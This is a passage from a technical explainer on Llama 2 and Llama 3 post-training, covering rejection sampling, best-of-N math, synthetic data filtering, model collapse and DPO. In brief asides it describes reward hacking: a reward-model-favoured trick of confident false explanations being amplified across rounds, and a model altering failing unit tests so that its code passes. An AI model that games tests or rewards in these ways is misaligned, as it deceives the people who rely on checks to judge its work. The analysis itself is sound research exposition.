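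Best-of-N sampling uses the same steps when the model answers users. The system samples N answers to a question and shows the user the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI's WebGPT did this in 2021. Best-of-N sampling has to generate N answers for every reply, whereas rejection sampling generates the extra answers once, during training. Researchers often use the two names interchangeably, and Lambert lists WebGPT among the users of rejection sampling.

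Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring answers wasn't new in July 2023 either. Touvron and colleagues likened their method to one in a 2020 paper by Scialom, and RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) had appeared in April 2023. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) credited both RAFT and Llama 2 with the idea of fine-tuning on best-of-N answers. ReST, a similar method from Google DeepMind, keeps every answer above a score threshold and raises the threshold during training. It came out in August 2023, a month after Llama 2, so it wasn't a precedent and is unlikely to have been a response.

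### Breadth and depth

Touvron and colleagues compared rejection sampling with PPO on breadth and depth. Rejection sampling is broader because the model generates K answers to each prompt, while PPO generates one. PPO is deeper because each new answer comes from a model that has already been updated on the previous step.

Suppose the chat model mentions scattering in one answer out of 20. With K at 30 answers per prompt, rejection sampling will probably find such an answer and train on it. But all 30 answers come from the same frozen model, so they will rarely include an explanation that only becomes likely once the model often mentions scattering. PPO may take longer to find the first good answer, but once it has made scattering more common, it can sample and reward better explanations of it in the same run.

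PPO also lowers the probability of bad answers directly. Rejection sampling discards the lower-scoring answers, so they become less likely only because training raises the probability of the selected ones.

When rejection sampling is repeated, each round samples from a model trained on the previous round's selected outputs. The Llama 2 team said that repeating the rounds made the method less different from PPO.

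### From V1 to V5

For each version from RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, the Llama 2 team sampled answers from its most recent model and scored them with the best reward model it had at the time. It started each new version again from the base model. Touvron and colleagues didn't report how many answers they sampled per prompt, but they plotted the highest and median reward for 1 to 100 samples. The highest reward rose with more samples while the median stayed flat. They interpreted the growing gap between the two as the potential gain from training on the best answer.

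After V4, the team ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced, and then sampled again. It didn't publish a comparison that isolates what PPO added. Llama 2-Chat was ahead of ChatGPT on Meta's own reward models by V3, so a lot of the improvement came before any PPO, though the growing preference dataset must account for some of that improvement.

Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this is closer to imitating a stronger model than to improving on its own attempts, since it may never have produced those answers. This approach also took much less compute than sampling separately for each size. Meta left the effects of training smaller models on the larger model's answers for later study.

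The most useful part of the account describes a problem with V3, which was better overall than earlier versions but struggled more to write poems that rhymed. Through V3, the team had trained each version only on answers from the version just before it. For later versions, the team added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, and reported that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem.

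Touvron and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but they referred to research on forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The training procedure could plausibly have this effect. V3 started from the base model and learned to be an assistant largely from V2's answers. If V2 rhymed a little less often than V1, and rhyme had little effect on the reward model's scores, nothing in the data would restore the skill, and each further round could weaken it more. Adding V1's best answers puts rhyming examples back into the data. The evidence for the regression and the remedy is thin, because the team noticed the problem by reading poems and gave no figures for either.

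The team also found that the best sampling temperature changed during training. The model divides its raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the odds more even. If one token leads another by 2 points, the odds are 7.4 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and 5.0 to 1 at 1.25. For a version of Llama 2-Chat trained with RLHF, the highest rewards among 10 to 100 samples came at temperatures between 1.2 and 1.3. A higher temperature gives more varied answers, which helps in the search for a high-reward one, but too high a temperature produces nonsense. Meta advised readjusting the temperature as the model changes.

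That range isn't a general rule; Lambert recommends 0.7 to 1.0. For Llama 3's multilingual prompts, Meta tried random temperatures between 0.2 and 1 in the early rounds, then used 0.6 in the last because higher temperatures made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. Meta also checked that each answer was in the right language before the reward model scored it. This suggests that Meta didn't trust the reward model to catch every fault that sampling at higher temperatures introduces.

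For Llama 3, K was typically between 10 and 30. In later rounds, the team added system prompts that asked for a particular tone, style or format, which could differ between subjects. For coding, for example, these prompts led to more comments and clearer variable names. The reward model can only select from the answers it is given, so the system prompts were a way to improve all K of them before selection. The team also more than doubled sampling speed by sharing the memory that holds the prompt across all K answers.

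### What the best of K answers gains

The benefit of a larger K is easy to calculate if no two answers have the same score. Give each answer a quantile, which is the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than it does. A random answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that all K answers fall below a quantile $t$ is $t^K$. The average quantile of the best one is then

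$$\frac{K}{K+1}$$

The same result follows without calculus. If we sample K + 1 answers from the original model and set one aside, each is equally likely to score highest under the reward model. The best of the other K therefore beats the one set aside with probability K/(K + 1).

To find the cost, we need to know how far this selection moves the model from where it started. Choosing the best of K multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile $q$ by $K q^{K-1}$. With K at 10, the very best answers become 10 times as probable, and an answer at the median becomes about 50 times less probable. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected answers. The $\ln K$ part is constant, and the average of $\ln q$ for the best of K answers is $-1/K$, so

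$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln K + (K-1)\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{K}\right) = \ln K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

The table gives the results in nats, the unit for divergences that use natural logarithms.

| K | Average quantile of the best answer | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 0.968 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 |

Going from 10 to 30 samples triples the compute used for sampling and raises the average quantile by 0.059. Going from 30 to 100 more than triples the compute again and adds another 0.022.

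Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Taking more samples can raise the probability of the better answer only from 50% to 100%, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the model rarely repeats itself, as with a long explanation of the sky, and too high when it often gives the same answer, as with "What is the capital of France?" The win rate of K/(K + 1) is also an upper limit, because identical answers tie.

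K therefore does a similar job to the KL penalty in PPO. Sessa and colleagues made the link exact by showing that the best-of-K distribution maximises a score minus $\beta$ times a KL penalty. The score is essentially the logarithm of the answer's quantile, and $\beta$ is 1/(K − 1), which gives 0.111 for K = 10 and 0.034 for K = 30. These values can't be compared with the 0.005 and 0.01 that Meta used in PPO because the scores are on different scales.

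Rejection sampling has a practical advantage because it uses only the order of the scores, not their scale. It doesn't need the whitening that Meta applied before PPO, and it isn't affected when a margin in the reward model's loss pushes scores towards the extremes. Also, no answer can become more than K times as probable in one round.

Best-of-K also achieves close to the highest win rate possible for how far it moves the model, measured by KL divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) found that it was never more than one percentage point below that maximum. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-K with resampling until an answer passes a fixed score, which is closer to the statisticians' method. Their formulas imply that to match the 0.909 win rate of best-of-10, resampling needs only 5.5 answers on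 average but moves the model by 1.70 nats instead of 1.40, so it disturbs the model's other abilities more.

### Why rounds go further than a larger K

Suppose a model has learned to answer as well as the best of 10 samples from the original. If we now take 10 samples from the new model, each one is already the winner of a group of 10, so the best of them is the winner of 100. In general, M rounds of K samples match one round of $K^M$. Sessa and colleagues built their method on this fact. The table shows what it means for a budget of 30 samples per prompt:

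| How the 30 samples are used | Equivalent single K | Average quantile | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of 30 | 30 | 0.968 | 2.43 |
| Two rounds of 15 | 225 | 0.996 | 4.42 |
| Three rounds of 10 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 |

Six rounds of picking the best of 10 answers, roughly what Meta did for Llama 3, would match picking the best of a million answers once. That figure is idealized, because it assumes that each round of fine-tuning reproduces the best-of-K distribution perfectly and that the reward model stays the same. Adding the best answers from earlier versions, as Meta did after V3, also holds the model back a little. But the calculation helps explain why a modest K was enough, and why adding rounds matters more than sampling more answers per round once a team can run several rounds.

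Sessa and colleagues tested this on a news-summarisation task. When they trained a model towards the best of 4, 8 or 16 answers from a fixed starting model, its reward levelled off, and it did so earlier with a smaller N. When they used only 2 or 4 answers but kept updating the model that produced them, the reward continued to rise. Both methods had about the same reward at each level of KL divergence. Repeated rounds therefore take less computation to reach a given reward, but they don't reduce how far the model drifts from its starting point.

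### The reward model's mistakes win too

All of this measures success by the reward model's score, which is partly wrong. If the score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, each with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 10 answers will score about 2.18 above average. Half of that is error, so selection improves true quality by only about 1.09.

Rare, large errors in the reward model are more dangerous. Suppose one answer in 100 uses a trick that the reward model always scores highest, such as a confident tone with a false explanation. The best of 10 answers has the trick 9.6% of the time, and the best of 30 has it 26% of the time. Repeated rounds amplify the trick just as they amplify good answers. With three rounds of 10 and the same reward model, the share of answers with the trick rises from 1% to 9.6%, then to 63%, then to more than 99.9%.

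New comparisons can stop this, because nearly one answer in ten contains the trick after the first round and annotators will see it often. Touvron and colleagues cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and suggested that their repeated updates might be why they didn't see reward scores diverge from human preferences. If so, the new reward models were probably the reason, since repeatedly updating only the chat model would make the divergence worse.

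### Research on the best of N after Llama 2

Several groups studied best-of-N sampling in 2024, and most of them wanted to get its quality without generating many samples for each answer. Beirami and colleagues at Google, whose January paper was among the first, came closest to giving Llama 2 as a reason for their work. They wrote that the method's success motivated their theory, and Llama 2's fine-tuning on best-of-N answers was one of several examples they gave. But they put at least as much weight on experiments showing that best-of-N often beat reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence, and OpenAI had been using the method since 2020, so Llama 2 was at most a contributing reason.

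Gui and colleagues mentioned Llama 2 only in their discussion of related work. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) cited it as an example of using best-of-N to build a training set. Both teams started from the problem of how much computation is needed to draw N samples for every answer, and neither presented Meta's recipe as the reason for its project.

Their experiments are still relevant to Meta's method because they included its basic training step as a baseline, and it did badly. Gui's team fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the best of 8 answers to prompts from Anthropic's public data and from a summarisation dataset, and it improved only marginally on the starting model. Amini's team tried the same thing with a small model that writes movie reviews and couldn't get high rewards without moving far from the original model. Sessa and colleagues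 also found that fine-tuning on the best answers worked less well than other ways of matching the best-of-N distribution.

In theory, copying the winners should work, because with unlimited data the fine-tuned model would match the best-of-N distribution exactly. With limited data, it uses each prompt inefficiently. Nine of ten answers go to waste, and the model learns what a good answer looks like but gets no direct signal about what to avoid. Each team fixed this differently:

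- Gui's team trained on the best and the worst answer together, with a loss that pushes their probabilities apart by the amount that best-of-N sampling would.
- Amini's team used PPO, but rewarded each answer according to how it ranked against other samples from the original model.
- Sessa's team, at Google DeepMind, combined copying the winner with a penalty for answers that scored below both of two samples from a slowly updated copy of the model.

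These results don't show that Meta's method failed, because the models in the experiments were much smaller than 70 billion parameters and the baselines used a single round of rejection sampling, while Meta ran several with a new reward model each time. They suggest that rejection sampling by itself misses much of the possible improvement. Meta seems to have reached a similar view, since it added PPO for Llama 2 and DPO for Llama 3, which both learn from worse answers too.

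Sessa and colleagues reported that Google also used the DeepMind method to fine-tune released models, including its open-weight Gemma 1.1 models. The method has less breadth than Llama 2's version, with three samples per prompt at each step, but far more depth, because its reference model changes continuously. Later work has tended to build on this line of research rather than on Meta's report. For example, *Faster WIND* (2024), which aims to make repeated best-of-N training more efficient, starts from the DeepMind method.

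*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) cites the Llama 3 report as evidence that best-of-N works remarkably well even when N is small. Its main objection to best-of-N is that increasing N keeps moving the answers further from the original model. The paper proposes an answer-time method that instead uses extra samples to get closer to a fixed target.

Attempts to repeat what Meta did have produced much less. The Allen Institute for AI tried rejection sampling for its open Tülu 3 recipe but left it out. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, says in his course that there has been no fully open reproduction of the method, which he finds "kind of confusing" because the steps are so simple. He guesses that the difficulty lies in training the reward model.

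## Model-generated training data

Rejection sampling trains a chat model on answers that a model wrote, but Meta used model-written text in many other ways for Llama 3. Models also wrote prompts, rated answers and taught smaller models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, most of the post-training data was model-generated, a year after Meta had relied on people to write 27,540 answers for Llama 2. Researchers call all of this synthetic data, but the term covers four things that can go wrong in different ways:

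- Model-written prompts, where a model invents the questions. They can be too similar or too easy.
- Model-written answers, where the model in training, or an earlier version of it, answers the prompts. Training on them can reinforce what the model already does, including its mistakes.
- Model-given labels, where a model picks the better of two answers or decides whether an answer is good enough to keep. The labels carry over the judge's blind spots.
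- Answers copied from a stronger model, usually called distillation. These can teach a model new skills, although Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation models learned ChatGPT's style much more readily than its accuracy.

### What academics already did by 2023

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write both prompts and answers. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from people and two from the model, and asked for new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an example input, if the task needed one, and an output. The team discarded any new instruction whose wording overlapped too much with an existing one.

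This produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked an example for each of 200 instructions and found that only 54% were fully valid. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the data raised its score on unseen tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Much of the gain probably came from learning the format, since the original GPT-3 mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop where it should.

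Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, adapted this method to copy a stronger model. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for under $600. Alpaca's dataset is about the same size as the one GPT-3 generated for its own fine-tuning, but its answers came from a better model than LLaMA.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* paper is the main precedent for using a model to label training data. Its model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful prompts, following a list of written principles, and was then trained on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers, while people still provided the helpfulness comparisons.

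Academics and Anthropic had tried all four kinds of synthetic data before Meta released Llama 2. Academics used it largely because they couldn't afford annotators, which Meta could. Meta's Llama 3 report is more interesting for how the team checked what the models wrote.

### Checking code by running it

Meta first trained a code expert by splitting off a copy of the pretraining run and continuing it on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. The team then used Llama 3 and this expert to write over 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, about a hundred times as many as the human-written answers for Llama 2. About a million came from this process:

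1. The team picks a random snippet of code and prompts the model to write a programming problem inspired by it.
2. The model solves the problem in a given programming language. The prompt includes general rules of good programming and asks the model to explain its thinking in comments.
3. A parser and a linter, programs that inspect code without running it, look for syntax errors, missing imports, uninitialised variables and similar faults.
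4. The model writes unit tests, which are short programs that check the solution's output. The team runs them with the solution in a container, an isolated environment.
5. If anything fails, the model gets the problem, its faulty solution and the error messages, and tries again.
6. The team keeps only the dialogues that end with code that passes every check.

The snippets add variety, because without them the model would probably keep generating the same exercises. The team cited outside research by Wei and colleagues for this step.

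About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. This figure differs from the model's error rate because it leaves out solutions the model never fixed. It may also include some that were right from the start, since the model could respond to a failed test by changing the test.

The bigger weakness is that the same model writes the solution and the tests. Suppose the model wrongly takes the median of an even-length list to be the upper of the two middle numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 10, its program returns 3 instead of 2.5, and its test also checks for 3, so the wrong program passes. The team acknowledged that its checks only approximate correctness. But they still provide information from outside the model, because running a program can reveal a crash that the model didn't predict.

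Meta also had Llama 3 translate programs from common languages such as Python and C++ into less common ones such as PHP and TypeScript, to improve the model's performance in the less common languages. It checked the translations by parsing, compiling and running them. This method significantly improved results on MultiPL-E, a test that covers many programming languages.

Running code doesn't help much with judging explanations or documentation, so for these the team used backtranslation. The model documents a snippet, tries to recreate the code from the documentation alone, and rates how faithful the new code is to the original. If a function removes duplicates from a list while keeping the order, and the documentation doesn't mention the order, the recreated code may scramble the list and get a low rating. The team generated about 1.2 million examples this way and kept the highest-rated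 ones. The remaining examples, roughly half a million of the 2.7 million, are presumably mostly translations.

A month after Llama 2, Meta researchers published a related method in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023). A model writes an instruction that each human-written document could answer, then selects the best pairs. People therefore wrote the answers in that method, whereas in Llama 3's method a person wrote only the original code.

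### Why the 405B model couldn't learn from itself

The Llama 3 team found that the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly when trained on data from a larger model. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output didn't help and could make it worse. The team introduced execution feedback to solve this problem. It published no figures for the comparison, but we would expect this result from the mathematics of fine-tuning.

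Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $x$. Fine-tuning on an answer moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$, which makes the answer more probable. If we sample answers from the model and train on all of them, the average direction is

$$\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_x \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

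because the probabilities always add up to 1. The updates cancel out on average, and with a limited sample what remains is noise. Now suppose we train only on answers that pass a test. The same calculation gives

$$\sum_{x \text{ passes}} \frac{p_\theta(x)}{P(\text{pass})}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta \log P(\text{pass})$$

so training now makes the model more likely to pass. All of the improvement comes from the selection. This describes the first update to the model that wrote the answers. Meta instead fine-tuned the pretrained model on a chat model's answers, but the conclusion is similar, because a perfect copy of the earlier chat model would be no better than it was.

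When a smaller model trains on a larger model's answers, the updates don't cancel out as they would with its own samples, because the answers come from a different distribution. The same explanation fits rejection sampling. The 405B model generates the K candidate answers itself, but a reward model trained on human comparisons picks the best one, so the selected answers no longer follow the 405B model's own distribution.

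The test needn't be perfect. If 60% of a model's solutions are right, and a checker passes 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, about 88% of those that pass are right. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied this a month before the Llama 3 report came out. They proved that in an idealised task with two possible labels and unlimited data, training on the filtered examples works perfectly as long as the generator's error rate is below

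$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is the share of correct examples that the checker keeps and $\psi$ is the share of wrong ones. In other words, the correct examples that survive must outnumber the wrong ones. For the checker above, the limit is an error rate of 83%. Beyond the limit, the trained model learns the opposite of the truth.

They also trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra, and had it generate 50 answers to each problem. At least one answer was within 1% of the truth 60.4% of the time, but the answer the model rated most probable was that close only 19.2% of the time.

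This principle was public before the Llama 3 report, and it was known within Meta because several of the researchers worked at the company's FAIR laboratory. The report added that the principle still held for a model near the frontier. Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model isn't always a better judge. When they filtered Llama 2's news summaries, using Llama 3 to choose among them gave worse results than using Llama 2.

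### Maths, and filters for everything else

The final answer to a maths problem can be checked, but the Llama 3 team had too few good problems and worked solutions to train on, so it turned mathematical text from the pretraining data into questions and answers. The team also drew up a taxonomy of mathematical skills and asked people to write problems for the skills where the model was weak.

Llama 3 then wrote several step-by-step solutions to each problem. The team filtered them by final answer and had Llama 3 judge whether they were valid. A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. To catch this, the team trained reward models to score individual steps as well as whole solutions. For harder problems, it used the step scores to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial solutions and concentrates on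 the promising ones. The team had Llama 3 mix written reasoning with Python code, and ran the code to detect invalid reasoning. It also had the model correct its own failed attempts.

DeepSeek-R1 later used a similar check as a reward, whereas Meta used it to choose examples for SFT.

Most general conversation has no such check, so Meta relied on filters. Simple rules dealt with habits such as too many emojis and exclamation marks, and the team limited the proportion of answers that contained phrases like "I'm sorry". It then scored the data in several ways:

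- Quality: an example counted as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter, or if Llama 3 gave it the maximum rating for accuracy, instruction following and tone (for code, the criteria were bugs and the user's intention).
- Difficulty: the 70B model tagged the intentions in each prompt, with more tags implying a harder prompt, and Llama 3 also rated the difficulty of each dialogue on a three-point scale.
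- Duplication: the team grouped similar dialogues, sorted each group by quality multiplied by difficulty, and went down the list, keeping a dialogue only if it was different enough from those it had already kept.

The quality filter kept an example if the reward model scored it in the top quarter or Llama 3 gave it the maximum rating, so more than a quarter of examples could pass. If Llama 3 gave the maximum rating to 40% of examples, and its ratings were unrelated to the reward model's scores, 55% would pass. The team said that the two signals often disagreed and that combining them missed the fewest good examples on its internal test set.

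For code, the Llama 3 team at first kept a rejection-sampled answer only if an earlier Llama 3 model rated both its correctness and its style acceptable. This strict filter made benchmark results worse because it mostly removed hard problems, whose answers are more likely to have flaws. The team restored some of these problems by revising the answers until they passed. Filtering for good answers also tends to favor easy questions, which helps explain why Meta scored difficulty separately.

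People still did much of the work on some tasks, such as teaching Llama 3 to use tools like a search engine. Meta first taught the model the basics with synthetic data so that human annotators had less to correct. The long-document data was almost entirely synthetic because reading a 100-page document to write one training example is tedious. It made up only 0.11% of the SFT examples. Human annotations made up 2.4% of the SFT data for other languages. The team avoided machine translation for these languages because it can produce unnatural language and cultural bias, but made an exception for maths problems, whose language is simple.

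### Does synthetic data ruin models?

Lambert concluded in Interconnects, from the Llama 3 report and others like it, that synthetic data can be better than human data, especially for demonstrations of hard tasks. He also called model collapse, the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on model-written data, "overblown", arguing that it happens only in a contrived setting where the original data is thrown away. The best-known paper on model collapse appeared in *Nature* the day after Meta's report.

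Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They gave the model each 64-token block of the text, had it write the next 64 tokens, and fine-tuned the next generation on the unfiltered output. The ninth generation, given a passage about medieval church towers, wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

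"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained on none of the original data, but only slightly when a random 10% of that data was kept.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) had tested the role of the original data directly. They trained small language models from scratch on children's stories, used each model to generate an equally large set of new stories, and trained the next model on either the new stories alone or the original stories plus all those generated so far.

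| Experiment | Original data | Filter on model-written text | Result on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Discarded after the first model | None | 20 to 28 points worse |
| Shumailov and colleagues | Random 10% kept | None | Slightly worse |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Discarded after the first model | None | Worse with each generation |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All kept, with all synthetic data | None | As good or better |

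Keeping all the data gives each model a bigger training set, but the added size doesn't explain the result. When the researchers discarded the original stories and generated enough synthetic ones to match the growing set, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

They explained the pattern with a simple linear model. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after six generations the error is 6 times that of the first model. If the data accumulates, generation $i$ adds at most $1/i^2$ of the first model's error, because the earlier data dilutes the new errors. The total is then at most 1.49 times the first model's error after six generations, and it always stays below 1.65 times. If the data is purely synthetic but grows in size each generation, generation $i$ adds $1/i$ of the first model's error, so the total is 2.45 times after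 six generations and keeps growing.

Lambert was therefore mostly right about the importance of the original data. But "only" is too strong, because Shumailov's models got slightly worse even with 10% of it, and Gerstgrasser's image models slowly got worse even when all the data was kept.

Retaining the original data doesn't fully explain Llama 3's success either. Shumailov and colleagues, like Meta, started from a pretrained model, though Meta's was far larger and had learned from trillions of tokens of mostly human text. Meta also had the advantage of filters and new human comparisons in every round, which Shumailov and colleagues deliberately left out to study indiscriminate use of generated data.

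The two sides also measured different things. Shumailov and colleagues asked whether a model still predicts the full range of human writing, including the rare parts, while Lambert compared individual answers. Suppose 95% of people explain the blue sky by scattering, often badly, and 5% mention something unusual, such as the blue sunsets on Mars. A model that always explains scattering clearly would give a better answer than most people, but a model trained only on its answers would not learn about the Martian sunsets. Synthetic answers can therefore be better individually but less varied as a set, and Meta didn't report how much variety Llama 3 lost.

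Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. They argued that the catastrophic forms of collapse are easy to avoid, but that losing rare cases and diversity is a real concern. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on accumulating data, so this isn't an independent assessment of it.

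### What changed outside Meta

Meta's Llama 3 report can't have influenced three well-known projects that might seem to follow its lead, because all three appeared in June 2024, a month before it. In one, Nvidia released its Nemotron-4 models, partly as tools for generating training data. According to Lambert, Nvidia used a lot of synthetic data in place of human preferences, though most people didn't consider the resulting chat model as strong as Meta's. In another, researchers at Tencent built a collection of a billion short descriptions of people, such as a chemistry teacher or a truck driver, and added one to each request so that a model would write more varied prompts.

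The third project, Magpie, used Meta's model weights rather than its report. Its developers gave Llama 3 chat models only the marker that opens a user's turn. The models had learned what usually follows that marker, so they wrote a plausible user question and then answered it. This method needs no human-written examples, whereas Self-Instruct needed 175.

The licence is a more likely source of Meta's influence, because only Meta could change it. In July 2024, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's output to improve other models, but required any such model that developers distributed to have a name beginning with "Llama". Lambert's explanation was that Meta benefits when other open models improve. The change let researchers legally use the 405B model's answers to reproduce Meta's own finding that smaller models learn well from larger ones. However, Nvidia had already offered Nemotron-4 for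 the same purpose, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly allowed distillation and had no naming condition. A model trained on synthetic data after that date is weak evidence of Meta's influence unless Llama generated the data.

Research since the report has mostly shifted to how good the filter has to be. *Spend Wisely* (2025) studied repeated training on answers that a reward model had filtered. The models' results on maths problems improved at first and then got worse when each round used the same amount of data. Results generally kept improving if the amount of data grew each round, though some still fell after very long training.

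*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It proves for a simple linear model that filtering can bring early improvement, but that repeated retraining pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate of the truth. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up. In one experiment, an image model began with 500 handwritten digits, and after 40 rounds of filtered retraining its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000. But unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the gains level off and can reverse. The setting is much simpler than a chat model's, but the result supports Meta's decision to keep collecting human comparisons, which update the reward model that selects the training data.

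By October 2026, researchers were working out how strict a verifier should be relative to the errors of the model it checks. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than training on unverified data and, in some settings, better than training on the full human-written dataset. These experiments support Lambert's claim more directly than anything in the Llama 3 report, which does not compare human and synthetic answers to the same prompts.

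## From PPO to DPO

Llama 2's post-training ended with PPO, while each of Llama 3's six post-training rounds ended with DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains the change in one sentence. The team had tried PPO, but DPO needed less compute and performed better. Two academic studies from the three months before the report had found that PPO performed better.

### How DPO removes the reward model

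Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that PPO maximises, the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and made use of the fact that it has an exact solution. For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability under the reference model, and $r(y)$ the answer's score. The best possible model is then

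$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This model takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring answers, more sharply when $\beta$ is small.

To check that nothing does better, rearrange the formula to give $r(y)$ and substitute that into the objective. The reference model drops out, leaving

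$$\beta \ln Z - \beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model gives the scattering explanation of the blue sky 20% of the time and the vague one 80% of the time, their scores are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The formula multiplies 0.2 by $e$ and leaves 0.8 unchanged, which gives 0.544 and 0.8. Dividing each by their sum, 1.344, gives new probabilities of 40.5% and 59.5%.

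We can also work backwards from the probabilities to the scores:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

In the example, the logarithm of 40.5/20 is about 0.7 and the logarithm of 59.5/80 is about −0.3, so the scores differ by 1, as they should. Every model is the best possible model for the scores that this formula assigns to its own answers. A chat model and its reference model can therefore serve as a reward model, which is the meaning of the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

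The remaining obstacle is $Z$, which is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give. But the ranking loss for reward models depends only on the difference between two scores, and $Z$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Substituting the formula into the ranking loss gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

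Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. To calculate the loss, we need the probability of each answer under the current model and under the reference model. The reference model doesn't change, so a team can calculate its probabilities once and store them. Training then looks much like SFT, with two answers per prompt instead of one.

Each update raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how far apart the two already are. The weight is $\beta/2$ at the start, when the model still equals its reference, and falls towards zero as the model comes to rank the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

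### Two different models with the same loss

Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1 for Llama 3. The table shows the loss for three outcomes of training on one pair. The changes in log-probability are in nats, so a gain of 5 makes an answer $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable. Over 284 tokens, the average answer length in Llama 3's preference data, that raises each token's probability by only about 1.8% on average.

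| Change in log probability of chosen answer | Change for rejected answer | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.313 |
| −10 | −20 | 10 | 0.313 |

In the second row, the model has become more likely to give the answer that the annotator preferred. In the third, it has become about 22,000 times less likely to give that answer, yet the loss is the same because the probability of the rejected answer has fallen further. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so the probability lost by these two has gone to other answers, which no annotator has compared.

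The Llama 3 team dealt with this by adding the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by 0.2. It borrowed the idea from papers published earlier in 2024, and said it wanted to keep the format of the answers intact and stop the chosen answer's probability from falling. With this term, the outcome in the second row has a lower loss than the one in the third.

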